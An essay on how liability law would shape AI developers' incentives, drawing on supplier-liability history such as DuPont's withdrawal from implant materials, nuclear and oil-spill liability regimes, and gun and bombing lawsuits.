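The largest-producer rule works worst for open-weight models, because the developer earns nothing from most copies and has little control over them. The developer can't recall them if it finds a dangerous flaw, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A licence can divide liability between the developer and the user, but it doesn't bind victims, who never agreed to it.

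Strict liability could stop a rich developer from releasing a model even when the release would do more good than harm. Suppose a free model would bring its users $500 million in benefits and cause $100 million in expected harm to strangers. Society would gain $400 million, but the developer would lose $100 million, so it would keep the model to itself or charge for access. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Under negligence, a court could decide that releasing this model was reasonable, but the victims would have to recover their losses from somebody else.

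A court may be unable to reach a foreign developer, whichever standard it uses. This became a practical problem for American companies in 2026. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

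If one of these models hurt somebody, an American court might have no way to collect damages from its developer. The largest company the court could reach would often be the deployer, the American business that used the model. The largest-producer rule would then hold liable a company much closer to the end user.

That could still improve safety. Suppose a business can run a Chinese model for $1 million a year or use an American one that costs $3 million a year to provide. The Chinese model does $4 million of expected harm a year and the American one does $1 million. The total annual cost to society, including harm, is $5 million for the Chinese model and $4 million for the American one.

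If only developers are liable, the American developer has to charge $4 million, while the Chinese developer's model still costs $1 million to run, so the business will choose the Chinese model. If the business has to pay whenever a court can't reach the developer, it faces the true costs of $5 million for the Chinese model and $4 million for the American one, so it chooses the American one. It could also keep the Chinese model and restrict what the model is allowed to do, if that removed enough of the risk. This only works if the business can pay for the harm.

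But when a criminal downloads the model and runs it at home, there is no deployer. The largest company within reach might be the website that hosted the file, the cloud provider that rented out the computer, or the company that made the chip inside it. The website could take the file down, although other copies would remain, and the cloud provider could close the account. The chip maker could do little except raise its prices for everybody, including people who buy the chips to play games.

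## Whether liable suppliers stop supplying

A supplier that can't tell its dangerous customers from its harmless ones can refuse to sell for a risky use instead of raising everybody's price. Several large American chemical companies did this in the early 1990s, after patients with failed implants sued the firms that had supplied the raw materials.

### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the joint that connects the jaw to the skull. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later, they noticed that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against using any more of them, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

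Each implant contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont. After Vitek went bankrupt, DuPont was the obvious company to sue. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

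DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling the material. If it earned $3,000 at five cents per implant, it supplied enough for 60,000 implants. To cover its legal costs, it would have had to charge about $670 for the material in each one.

The law favored DuPont throughout. Mansfield (1995) argues in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability* that American courts protect the supplier of a properly made, multi-purpose material unless the material is dangerous in most or all of its uses. In one case, a worker caught her gloved hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning pig intestines. The company that supplied the chain knew about the danger and had redesigned the machine to remove it, but an appeals court overturned the jury's verdict against the company.

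Mansfield represented DuPont in the implant cases, so he isn't neutral, but his economic argument is good. A chain or a polymer can have hundreds of uses, and finding out the dangers of each could cost more than the material is worth.

This protection didn't keep DuPont in the market. In a January 1993 letter to customers, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont cited the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers and said it would stop selling material for permanent implants within about a year. It would still sell to makers of temporary implants, but only directly and under a contract with special terms on risk.

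Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened suppliers, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mostly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest wanted the implant maker to promise to cover their losses and to prove it had the money. A vice president of Medtronic, which makes pacemakers, told the Senate that even some chip manufacturers had refused to supply chips for implants.

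### Fewer new implants

Galasso and Luo studied whether these refusals reduced research on implants other than jaw and breast implants, which they left out because demand for those might have fallen anyway. They took about 46,000 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995, which the patent office sorts into roughly 2,700 narrow categories, and used a program to search the text for signs that a patent was for an implant. If at least 80% of the patents in a category were for implants, as with artificial vocal cords, they counted it as an implant category. The remaining categories, such as finger bandages, served as the control group.

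Before 1990, patenting followed similar trends in both groups. From 1990, implant patenting fell behind, and the gap was about four times as large in 1995 as in 1990, which is consistent with a gradual loss of suppliers.

Implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 Galasso and Luo would have expected, a shortfall of 36%. That percentage comes from the 2019 version of their study. The appendix to the published version, Galasso and Luo (2022), gives almost identical estimates of the number of missing patents.

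Implant patenting probably did fall behind, but perhaps by much less than 36%. Galasso and Luo's main method assumes that implant categories would otherwise have gained as many patents as the other categories, which is demanding because they were smaller to begin with. Two alternative models in the published appendix compare percentage growth instead, and they imply shortfalls of only about 14% and 27%. The 14% figure is barely distinguishable from chance.

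The loss of suppliers seems to explain a large part of the fall in patenting by American implant makers. Their patenting fell significantly even relative to foreign firms in the same categories. Those firms sold to the same American patients under the same liability law, but they could buy materials more easily from suppliers outside the United States. The comparison helps rule out the possibility that patients had become afraid of implants, or that implant makers had become afraid of being sued themselves. Hospital records also show no clear drop in implant operations.

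The six largest device companies lost less than the rest of the industry, perhaps because they could afford to cover their suppliers' losses or find new suppliers abroad. Patents in the most-cited fifth also fell behind, so the shortfall wasn't limited to trivial inventions.

Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $11.9 billion a year for four kinds of device, or $4.1 billion on their most cautious assumption, that only a fifth of hospitals would consider a typical new device. They combined the estimated fall in applications to the FDA with other economists' estimates of what a new device is worth. For instance, a new hip implant adds about $8,165 of value per operation, so with 127,000 hip replacements a year, it would be worth about $1 billion annually if every hospital considered using it.

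I would treat even the lower figure as a rough guess. About 70% of the estimated loss comes from cardiac catheters, and the calculation doesn't fully count the injuries that the missing devices might have caused. Galasso and Luo call the calculation illustrative.

### Congress exempts the suppliers

After several failed attempts, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. The Act lets a supplier of raw materials or parts get out of a lawsuit early if it had no role in designing, testing or making the implant and its material wasn't defective. According to Walter and Richards's *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1999), the Act doesn't cover the silicone in silicone gel breast implants. Nuclear suppliers had earlier refused to sell without legal protection too.

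The Domestic Policy Council's *Statement of the President* (1998), a draft of President Clinton's signing statement, justifies the Act by these suppliers' fear that defending themselves would cost far more than they earned from the sales, even though no court had ever found them liable. So the Act's main benefit was to quickly end cases that suppliers would probably have won anyway. In its first 18 years, suppliers used it in five cases and won all five.

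A year after the Act, device makers had seen only a modest improvement in supplies, according to Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials*. American implant patenting began to recover in 2000 and by 2002 was back to its old level relative to other devices. The Act may not explain all of the recovery, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better contracts. Patenting never rose above its old level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that firms had abandoned projects rather than postponed them.

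### Why DuPont dropped heart valves too

DuPont's decision makes sense for a company that sells one material to many industries. Galasso and Luo explain it with a model in which a supplier sells the same input to a small, risky market and a much larger, safe one.

Suppose a polymer costs its supplier nothing to produce, and implant makers value a unit at anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging $50, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit brings an expected $40 of liability, the most profitable price is $70 and only 30% buy. Once the expected liability reaches $100 per unit, the supplier can't make a profit at any price and stops supplying.

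A supplier loses very little money by leaving a market if nearly all its profit comes from elsewhere. In DuPont's industry, polymer sales for implants were worth about $1 for every $20,000 of other sales. As the model predicts, Galasso and Luo found no decline in patents for the polymers used in implants, even among DuPont's own patents. Research by the suppliers' customers did suffer.

If the $100 of liability in the model matched the harm, Wentworth would want the market to close. But DuPont could learn almost nothing from its legal bills about how much harm a heart valve does. A heart valve can save someone's life and contains only a few cents' worth of polymer, so its maker could probably have paid hundreds of times the normal price for the polymer.

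Galasso and Luo suggest several reasons why suppliers didn't charge more instead. Suppliers often sold through wholesalers, so an implant maker could have bought material meant for somebody else. Writing a separate contract with each small customer would have cost more than the sales were worth. After Vitek's collapse, people also had trouble agreeing on how big the risk was.

The implant case suggests a problem with the largest-producer rule, which would have made DuPont liable by design. DuPont left the market even though it kept winning in court, and it would have had a stronger reason to leave if it had expected to lose. Erdil could fairly reply that he doesn't intend the rule for products like jaw implants, which injure the people who choose to have them. But a supplier deciding whether to keep a customer cares about the size of the claims, whoever the victims are.

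### When an AI developer would do the same

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where liability could lead suppliers to stop supplying. They expect this when a large company supplies something essential to many markets, the firms that build on it are small and could go bankrupt, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to write a good contract. The case of a startup building a medical tool on a leading developer's model fits these conditions closely.

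The tool might, for example, help rural doctors recognise strokes, doing $2 million of good a year and $300,000 of expected harm through mistakes. The startup has almost no assets, so a developer liable for whatever the startup can't pay expects to pay nearly all of the $300,000. The developer earns $50,000 a year from the startup, so it has to charge another $250,000 to break even. If the startup can't raise that much from rural clinics, the developer will cut it off, and society will lose $2 million of benefits to avoid $300,000 of harm.

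Another customer might have a tool that finds unprotected computers on the internet. Each year it does $100,000 of good and $300,000 of harm, mostly by helping people break into those computers. The developer cuts this customer off for the same reason, but here society gains $200,000 a year, so this is the kind of withdrawal the rule is meant to cause.

The developer makes the same decision in both cases because it compares its liability with what it can collect, while society should compare the harm with the total benefit. The difference matters most when a customer does a lot of good but makes very little money from it. (A higher price can drive out harmless customers for a similar reason, even if the supplier stays in the market.)

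AI developers have some advantages over DuPont. A developer that hosts its model can bill for every request, and nobody can buy access to a closed model from a wholesaler's leftover stock. The developer can also block one dangerous use without giving up a whole industry. Medicine and cybersecurity are likely to bring in far more than 0.005% of its revenue, so it has a good reason to work out the contracts. I expect a liable developer to abandon small and unprofitable uses, but not medicine as a whole.

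The foreign implant makers show that refusing to sell doesn't always end the activity. A startup that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one. If the Chinese model were nearly as accurate, this would be a good outcome for the stroke tool. It would be a bad outcome for the tool that finds unprotected computers, because its victims would have even less chance of collecting compensation.

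### Lawsuits against the maker

Liability can also encourage research, because a company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to invent safer products. Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research and development relative to their size. This is only a correlation. Insurers may charge companies that invent a lot more because they consider new products risky.

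Galasso and Luo found in a 2017 study that when states changed their laws to protect doctors from malpractice claims, medical device patenting fell relative to other states. Doctors use these devices, and they are more willing to buy safer ones if they might have to pay for an injury, which gives manufacturers a reason to develop them. The finding supports the claim that user liability can improve products as well as users' behaviour, at least when the users are professionals with money or insurance.

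Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), looks at what happens when patients sue the company that made the device. It follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and covers 37 groups of lawsuits, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies.

Companies were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA for a new product of the same type while fighting one of these groups of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average. Their competitors also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Some of this delay may be tactical, since a plaintiff's lawyer can use a safer redesign as evidence that the original was defective.

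Companies introduced as many new products as before in other categories, including closely related ones, and their patenting didn't slow down. The number of new products in the affected category recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

In 2019 the FDA released six million reports of device problems that it had previously kept from the public, and a similar pattern followed. Kao and Cunningham (2026) found in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, but the new devices were safer and of higher quality. Counting new products can therefore exaggerate the harm liability does to innovation, because one safe device may be worth more than two dangerous ones.

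Galasso and Luo's studies suggest that it matters a lot which company in the product chain the victims sue. Suing the maker slowed one type of product for a few years and made it safer. Suing the supplier held back research on implants that had never hurt any of the plaintiffs, and Galasso and Luo found no sign that the supplier's own research changed. The comparison is imperfect because most of the 45 companies were big enough to survive their lawsuits and Vitek wasn't. But it is a good reason to hold the company that designs the dangerous product liable before any richer company that sells it ingredients.

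An AI developer supplies the stroke startup with a general-purpose ingredient, but it also designs the model that makes the mistakes and can retrain it. It could therefore do much more than DuPont to make the final product safer, so liability would be more useful and less likely to make the developer stop supplying.

### Benefits the developer can't collect

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make AI developers withhold too much, even if every award matched the harm exactly, because a developer would pay for all the damage people did with its model but receive only part of the benefit they created. He thinks this is a general problem with strict liability, and especially serious for models that can help with almost anything.

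Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay for the theft. It would also have to pay if a model that sends emails efficiently helped a criminal spread malware. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept this. He adds that a developer is more likely to make its model refuse useful questions, such as how much of a common medicine is safe to take, than to leave the market altogether.

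Suppose an AI developer's model gets a million requests for help with code that tests a network's security. Each answer is worth $5 to the person who asked and earns the developer 10 cents. One person, who is never caught, uses the code in an attack that costs strangers $1 million. Answering all the requests does $5 million of good and $1 million of harm. But a liable developer that can't change its price would earn $100,000 and owe $1 million, so it would program the model to refuse.

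Under a negligence rule, the developer would let the model keep answering if it expected a court to find that reasonable. Society would be $4 million better off than if the model refused, but nobody would compensate the strangers who were harmed.

Defenders of strict liability have several replies, the oldest of which is Wentworth's point about trains. An English court made it in *Powell v. Fall* in 1880, when the judge wrote that a dangerous machine that doesn't earn enough to pay for its damage is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan answers that real markets don't always work this way, and that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market even though they did far more good than harm.

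A developer that can charge for each answer could raise its price instead of ceasing to supply. Adding 90 cents to the price of the security code could cover the whole $1 million, and everyone would still buy an answer worth $5. Paying customers therefore keep the benefits as long as the developer can raise its price without losing many customers. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for free models, flat monthly subscriptions and benefits to people who aren't customers, such as patients whose hospital network is safer because somebody tested it.

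Shavell and Weil would deal with those outside benefits through subsidies. In principle, the developer would pay for all the harm, and the government would pay the developer for the good it can't charge for. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't work. If the developer received $10 million a year whatever its model did, it would still save $900,000 by refusing the million requests. The government would have to pay more than 90 cents for each answer, and also subsidize every other useful thing a model might be too cautious to do. He seems right that no government is likely to manage that.

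The best reply is Weil's proposal to use strict liability only for unusually dangerous capabilities. A developer would pay regardless of fault if its model helped someone design a new virus, but it would be liable for harm from coding lessons or email only if it had been negligent. Like Erdil's rule, this would apply only to very dangerous technology, so it would preserve most of the ordinary benefits of AI.

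Ramakrishnan has two main objections to this narrower rule. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to companies that merely sell dangerous things, although he accepts that a legislature could change that. He also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around the dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is probably over the line, but it isn't obvious whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software is, or one that finds them only in simple software. He thinks a court would end up weighing risks against benefits, as it does under negligence.

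This objection seems much weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. Very few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot for help designing a virus, so little is lost if a liable developer refuses nearly all of them. But people who defend computer systems need to find the same flaws as attackers do. Ramakrishnan expects that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, even an open-weight one, might sometimes prevent more attacks than it causes.

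A liable developer could still supply defenders it had vetted, much as DuPont went on supplying temporary implants under contract. Restricting supply this way would mainly hurt small software companies that couldn't pass the vetting or pay for the developer's insurance, and which may need the most help with security.

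## Who pays for nuclear accidents, oil spills, shootings and bombings

Nuclear suppliers got protection from lawsuits four decades before implant suppliers did. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to sell reactors because an accident could bankrupt them, and no insurer would cover the whole risk. Governments responded with channelling, which directs all claims from an accident to one named party. For reactors, that party is the company that runs the plant, even if a richer company designed the reactor.

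### Nuclear plants

Two sets of treaties, the Paris and Vienna conventions, make a nuclear plant's operator solely liable for an accident and cap what it owes, according to *Back in Play*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The operator is liable whether or not it was careless. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the victims claim from the operator and don't have to prove whose mistake it was. Only the operator needs insurance for the accident, instead of every firm that supplied the plant. Above the cap, the state can act as insurer of last resort, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*.

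The operator is the reactor's end user, so channelling liability to the operator is a form of user liability. Unlike most gun owners, though, the operator needs a licence and usually has to show it can pay the capped amount before starting the reactor.

The United States reaches a similar result by a different route. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 lets victims sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays for whoever turns out to be liable, so the supplier owes them nothing in practice. The money comes in layers. These are the amounts in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the American nuclear regulator last revised in July 2025:

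| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Every reactor owner, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge if the pool may run out | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The first layer costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. Owners pay nothing into the pool until an accident happens, and then no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). At that rate, collecting everything in the second and third layers would take almost seven years.

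Nobody has ever had to pay into the pool, since no American accident has used up the first layer. The most expensive accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who had fled and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and some did.

Friedman's plan for AI developers to share the cost of a catastrophe resembles this pool and has the same weakness. An owner with one reactor pays about $158 million towards a huge accident, whether it happens at their own plant or someone else's. Preventing a $16 billion accident therefore saves that owner only about 1% of the damage to the public. But an owner whose own plant had the accident would also lose the reactor, which can be worth billions, and that is probably a much bigger incentive. The pool does give owners a reason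 to watch each other. After Three Mile Island they set up an institute that inspects every plant, although they also feared that another accident would end the industry.

A liability cap deliberately makes even a rich company judgment-proof for harm above the cap. Suppose a safeguard would halve a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to the public. It would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, but an operator whose liability is capped at $360 million would save only $18,000 a year in expected damages. If the accident would also destroy the operator's $5 billion reactor, the safeguard would save it another $250,000 a year. That still gives the operator only about half the incentive it should have to protect the public, so nuclear safety depends heavily on regulators.

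Japan's law set no cap on a nuclear operator's liability. The Fukushima accident in 2011 cost more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion), including the clean-up, and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, survived only because the state lent it money and took it over. About 4,000 people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court rejected the claim because the law put all the liability on the operator.

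### India tries charging the supplier

India passed its first nuclear liability law in 2010, when many Indians were still angry about Bhopal. A gas leak at a pesticide plant there had killed thousands in 1984, and the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, had settled for $470 million. Lawmakers didn't want another foreign company to pay so little.

The 2010 law still made the operator pay the victims, up to ₹1,500 crore (about $180 million at recent exchange rates). But Frontline's *Provisions of the Act* (2015) reproduces two sections that alarmed suppliers. Section 17(b) let the operator recover its payments from a supplier that provided defective equipment or substandard services, even if their contract didn't mention this. Section 46 kept other Indian laws in force alongside the Act. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* takes this to mean that a supplier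 could face criminal charges or ordinary damages claims after an accident, and it describes both ideas as previously unheard of in international nuclear law.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the suppliers' exposure as open-ended. Section 17(b) alone doesn't seem to justify that, because an operator can recover only what it has paid, and $180 million is small next to the price of a large reactor. Any unlimited exposure would have to come from Section 46, whose text mentions only proceedings against the operator. The Indian government published answers to common questions to reassure suppliers, but General Electric replied, according to the Tribune, that "it is the law that prevails and not the clarification".

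Recourse against suppliers wouldn't have given the victims more money either. Critics of the nuclear industry pointed out in The Hindu that the operator, a state-owned company, could sue the supplier but the victims could not. The arguments for recourse were about incentives and sparing Indian taxpayers.

Russia responded much as Coase would predict. An earlier agreement between the two governments had exempted Russian suppliers from liability for reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, according to IDSA's *Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant and Civil Nuclear Liability*. The American Nuclear Society's *Are India's nuclear deals going south?* reports that when India wanted the next two reactors there to come under the 2010 law, the Russians added the cost of insurance to the price. The Indian operator would therefore pay in advance for the right to claim money back after an accident.

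American companies stayed away. India and the United States agreed on an insurance pool in 2015 to cover suppliers' risk, but CSIS reports that it failed to catch on, largely because companies worried about the cost of insurance and thought they would still be exposed to liability. Suppliers can't easily include a risk in their prices when nobody can estimate it, which was also one of the problems with polymers for implants. Russia's nuclear supplier is state-owned, so it could probably tolerate the uncertainty better than a private company.

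Liability wasn't the only obstacle, though. Indian officials told The Tribune that General Electric was complaining because it had no working example of the reactor it wanted to sell. Westinghouse, the other main American candidate, went bankrupt in 2017 after losing billions of dollars on reactors in the United States. Nuclear power is also expensive in India. CSIS puts it at about ₹6 per kilowatt-hour, compared with ₹3.1 to ₹3.5 in recent auctions for solar power with storage. CSIS still considers the liability law the toughest obstacle to nuclear trade, but American companies might have sold few reactors even without the law.

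In December 2025, India replaced the law with the *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (The Gazette of India, 2025), known as the SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if a written contract allows it. The other ground for recourse is that an individual meant to cause the damage. Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, points out that the Act also drops Section 46, so victims can no longer use other Indian laws against the operator.

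An operator with enough bargaining power can still insist on recourse in its contract. That seems reasonable, because the buyer and seller of a reactor are large organisations that negotiate for years over a single product.

The Act also changed the caps. The limit for the largest reactors doubled to ₹3,000 crore, or about $360 million, which is the figure most reports mention. But the 2010 law applied the ₹1,500 crore limit to almost every power reactor, and the new limits fall with size:

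| Heat output of the reactor | Operator's limit (crore) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 megawatts | ₹3,000 | $360 million |
| 1,500 to 3,600 megawatts | ₹1,500 | $180 million |
| 750 to 1,500 megawatts | ₹750 | $90 million |
| 150 to 750 megawatts | ₹300 | $36 million |
| Up to 150 megawatts | ₹100 | $12 million |

A private company that runs one of the small modular reactors India hopes to attract could therefore owe as little as $12 million. The government pays the rest, up to a total of 300 million Special Drawing Rights, a unit of account based on several currencies. This limit is roughly $400 million, about a fortieth of the American total. If the damage exceeds the limit, the government "may take additional measures" but doesn't have to. The government also pays instead of the operator if the cause is terrorism, war or an exceptional natural disaster, so an Indian operator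 might owe nothing after a tsunami like the one at Fukushima.

It is too early to tell whether suppliers will come. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only after issuing detailed rules (Webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules*, 2026). It published draft rules in August and took comments until 4 September (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). Under the draft, experts would review the operators' limits every five years (The Pioneer, *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators*, 2026). American companies prepared a joint response after a briefing that covered liability, among other topics (The New Indian Express, *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India on SHANTI*, 2026).

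### Oil spills

After the Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments decided that both the shipowner and the owner of the oil should pay for tanker spills, with the shipowner paying first.

Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's registered owner pays for pollution damage regardless of fault. The convention limits the owner's liability according to the ship's size, up to 89.77 million Special Drawing Rights (roughly $120 million) for the largest tankers. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs a certificate of insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The owner loses the limit if they caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

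A fund then pays what the shipowner doesn't, up to a combined total of 203 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), or roughly $280 million. In countries that have joined a supplementary fund, the limit is 750 million SDR, or about $1 billion. The money comes from companies, mostly refiners, that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year.

This is fairly close to residual producer liability, except that a refiner's contribution depends on how much oil it receives rather than on which ships it hires. A refiner that receives 5% of the oil pays 5% of the bill for a spill, even if it hired only the safest tankers and a rival hired the tanker that sank.

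The first limits were much too low. In 2002 the Prestige sank off Spain and caused more than €1 billion in damage, but the shipowner's insurance and the fund could pay only about €170 million. Governments raised the limits by about half in 2003 and created the supplementary fund.

The convention also protects the company that charters the ship, which is often far richer than the shipowner. The oil company Total had inspected and chartered the tanker Erika, which broke up off Brittany in 1999. In 2012 France's highest court for civil and criminal cases held that Total had been reckless and so lost this protection, which made it jointly liable for damages of about €200 million. As with Standard Oil and its safety manuals, getting involved in safety helped make Total liable. But the law should not reward charterers for failing to inspect ships, because that would make them more dangerous.

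The number of large tanker spills has fallen by more than 90% since the 1970s. Liability may have contributed, but ships also got double hulls and better navigation equipment, and port inspections became stricter.

The United States never joined these conventions. Its 1990 law makes a ship's owner or operator pay for a spill, and makes the leaseholder pay if the oil comes from an offshore well. When BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, the law capped damages at $75 million on top of clean-up costs. BP waived the cap, and the disaster cost it more than $65 billion. The manufacturer of the safety device that had failed to seal the well paid BP $250 million in a settlement, less than 0.4% of BP's costs. BP was both the operator and the richest company involved, so it would have been the defendant under either position on liability.

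### Guns

American law protects gun manufacturers from liability but does not make a licensed, insured operator liable instead. In the late 1990s, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun companies over the cost of shootings. Hay and Spier note that such suits generally failed, but that several were still pending when Congress began considering bills to stop them. The companies argued that the legal costs alone could ruin them.

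Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. It bars most civil suits against manufacturers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. The main exceptions allow a suit when:

- A seller supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it.
- A manufacturer or seller knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, and this led to the harm.
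- A defect in the gun caused the injury during normal or foreseeable use. This doesn't apply if somebody fired the gun deliberately while committing a crime.
- The company broke a contract or warranty.

The statute also requires licensed sellers to provide a lock or other safety device with almost every handgun. An owner who uses one gets immunity from most suits if somebody takes the gun without permission and misuses it. This rewards careful owners, as a negligence rule would. But many owners probably never use the locks, and the requirement gives manufacturers no reason to invent a better one.

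The exceptions matter most for dealers. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered the gun shop Badger Guns to pay almost $6 million to two police officers. A teenager had shot them with a pistol that another man had bought there for him, and the jury decided that the shop should have noticed. The officers later settled for $1 million, still more than most shooters could pay.

Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the exception for illegal marketing. They argued that Remington had broken Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices by advertising its rifle in a way that encouraged violence. The state's supreme court let the case proceed in 2019, and in 2022 the families of nine victims settled for $73 million. Remington had gone bankrupt by then, so its insurers paid. The gunman's rifle belonged to his mother, and her estate's insurance had paid 16 families and survivors a total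 of $1.5 million.

The Sandy Hook settlements support Erdil's point about money, since the manufacturer's side paid almost 50 times as much as the owner's. They also show that the largest producer of a dangerous product may not be very large. Remington couldn't have paid for many such settlements without insurance.

Mexico tried a broader version of the argument in 2021, when it sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor for about $10 billion. The money was for the cost of violence by drug cartels, which get many of their guns from American shops. Mexico claimed that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. If the manufacturers were aiding and abetting illegal sales, they had broken federal law and would lose their protection.

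In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime means taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. The manufacturers sold to distributors, which sold to dealers, and Mexico hadn't identified a particular illegal sale that any manufacturer had helped with. Failing to cut off suspect dealers was not enough, nor was designing guns that might appeal to cartel members.

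The ruling leaves manufacturers with little financial reason under federal law to stop the worst dealers from selling to criminals, which the Chicago stings suggest would work. It doesn't protect dealers in the same way. Mexico had also sued five Arizona gun shops over their own sales, and in 2024 a federal judge let that case go forward.

Some states have tried to use the exception for illegal sales and marketing. By the end of 2025 at least ten, including New York, California and Illinois, had passed laws that set standards of conduct for gun companies. New York's, for example, requires them to use reasonable controls to keep guns away from traffickers and people who can't legally own one. A company that knowingly fails to do so has broken a law on gun sales, so a victim can sue it without proving that it helped with a crime. A federal appeals court upheld New York's law in July 2025 but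 didn't decide how it would apply in particular cases. Most other states have their own laws protecting the industry.

The state laws are closer to a negligence rule than to Erdil's rule, because a manufacturer with good controls owes nothing for a massacre, even if the shooter can't pay for the harm.

### Fertilizer bombs and hijacked aircraft

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer. His accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought two tons of it from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas under a false name. A court later ordered Nichols to pay $14.5 million in restitution, which he has no realistic way to earn in prison.

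Victims sued ICI Explosives, claiming that it had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb, had sold an explosive grade as fertilizer, and could have made it harder to detonate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled against them. The judges reasoned that ICI couldn't have been expected to foresee that someone would build such a bomb, because doing so took so much skill and so many other ingredients. They also found that the product wasn't defective, because it was no more dangerous than its buyers would expect.

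The second reason is odd when the victims did not buy the product. Nichols wanted the ammonium nitrate because he knew how dangerous it was, but the people in the building had no say in the purchase. A test based on what buyers expect covers injuries to buyers but ignores harm to other people.

The result may still have been right. Farmers use ammonium nitrate in huge amounts, and a National Research Council committee concluded in 1998 that nobody had found a practical way to stop it from exploding. If no safeguard exists, making the manufacturer pay for attacks mostly raises the price for farmers. Checking buyers' identities looks more promising, since Nichols used a false name. Congress ordered such checks in 2007 and officials proposed rules in 2011, but the rules still weren't in force more than a decade later. The European Union has banned the sale of concentrated ammonium nitrate to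 the general public since 2021.

Boeing did worse than ICI in court. Families of people killed on 11 September 2001 claimed that the cockpit doors on the two Boeing aircraft that crashed into the Pentagon and a field in Pennsylvania were too easy to break through. Boeing argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks. In 2003 the federal judge Alvin Hellerstein let the claims proceed, reasoning that a crash is a foreseeable result of hijackers getting into the cockpit.

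The products distinguish the two cases better than foreseeability does. Both attacks were rare crimes by determined people, so calling only one foreseeable may look inconsistent. A cockpit door is partly meant to keep intruders out, and Boeing could have fitted a stronger one. ICI's product worked as intended, and it isn't clear that anyone knew how to make it safer. The two rulings therefore fit the idea that the producer should pay for deliberate harm when it could have helped to prevent it.

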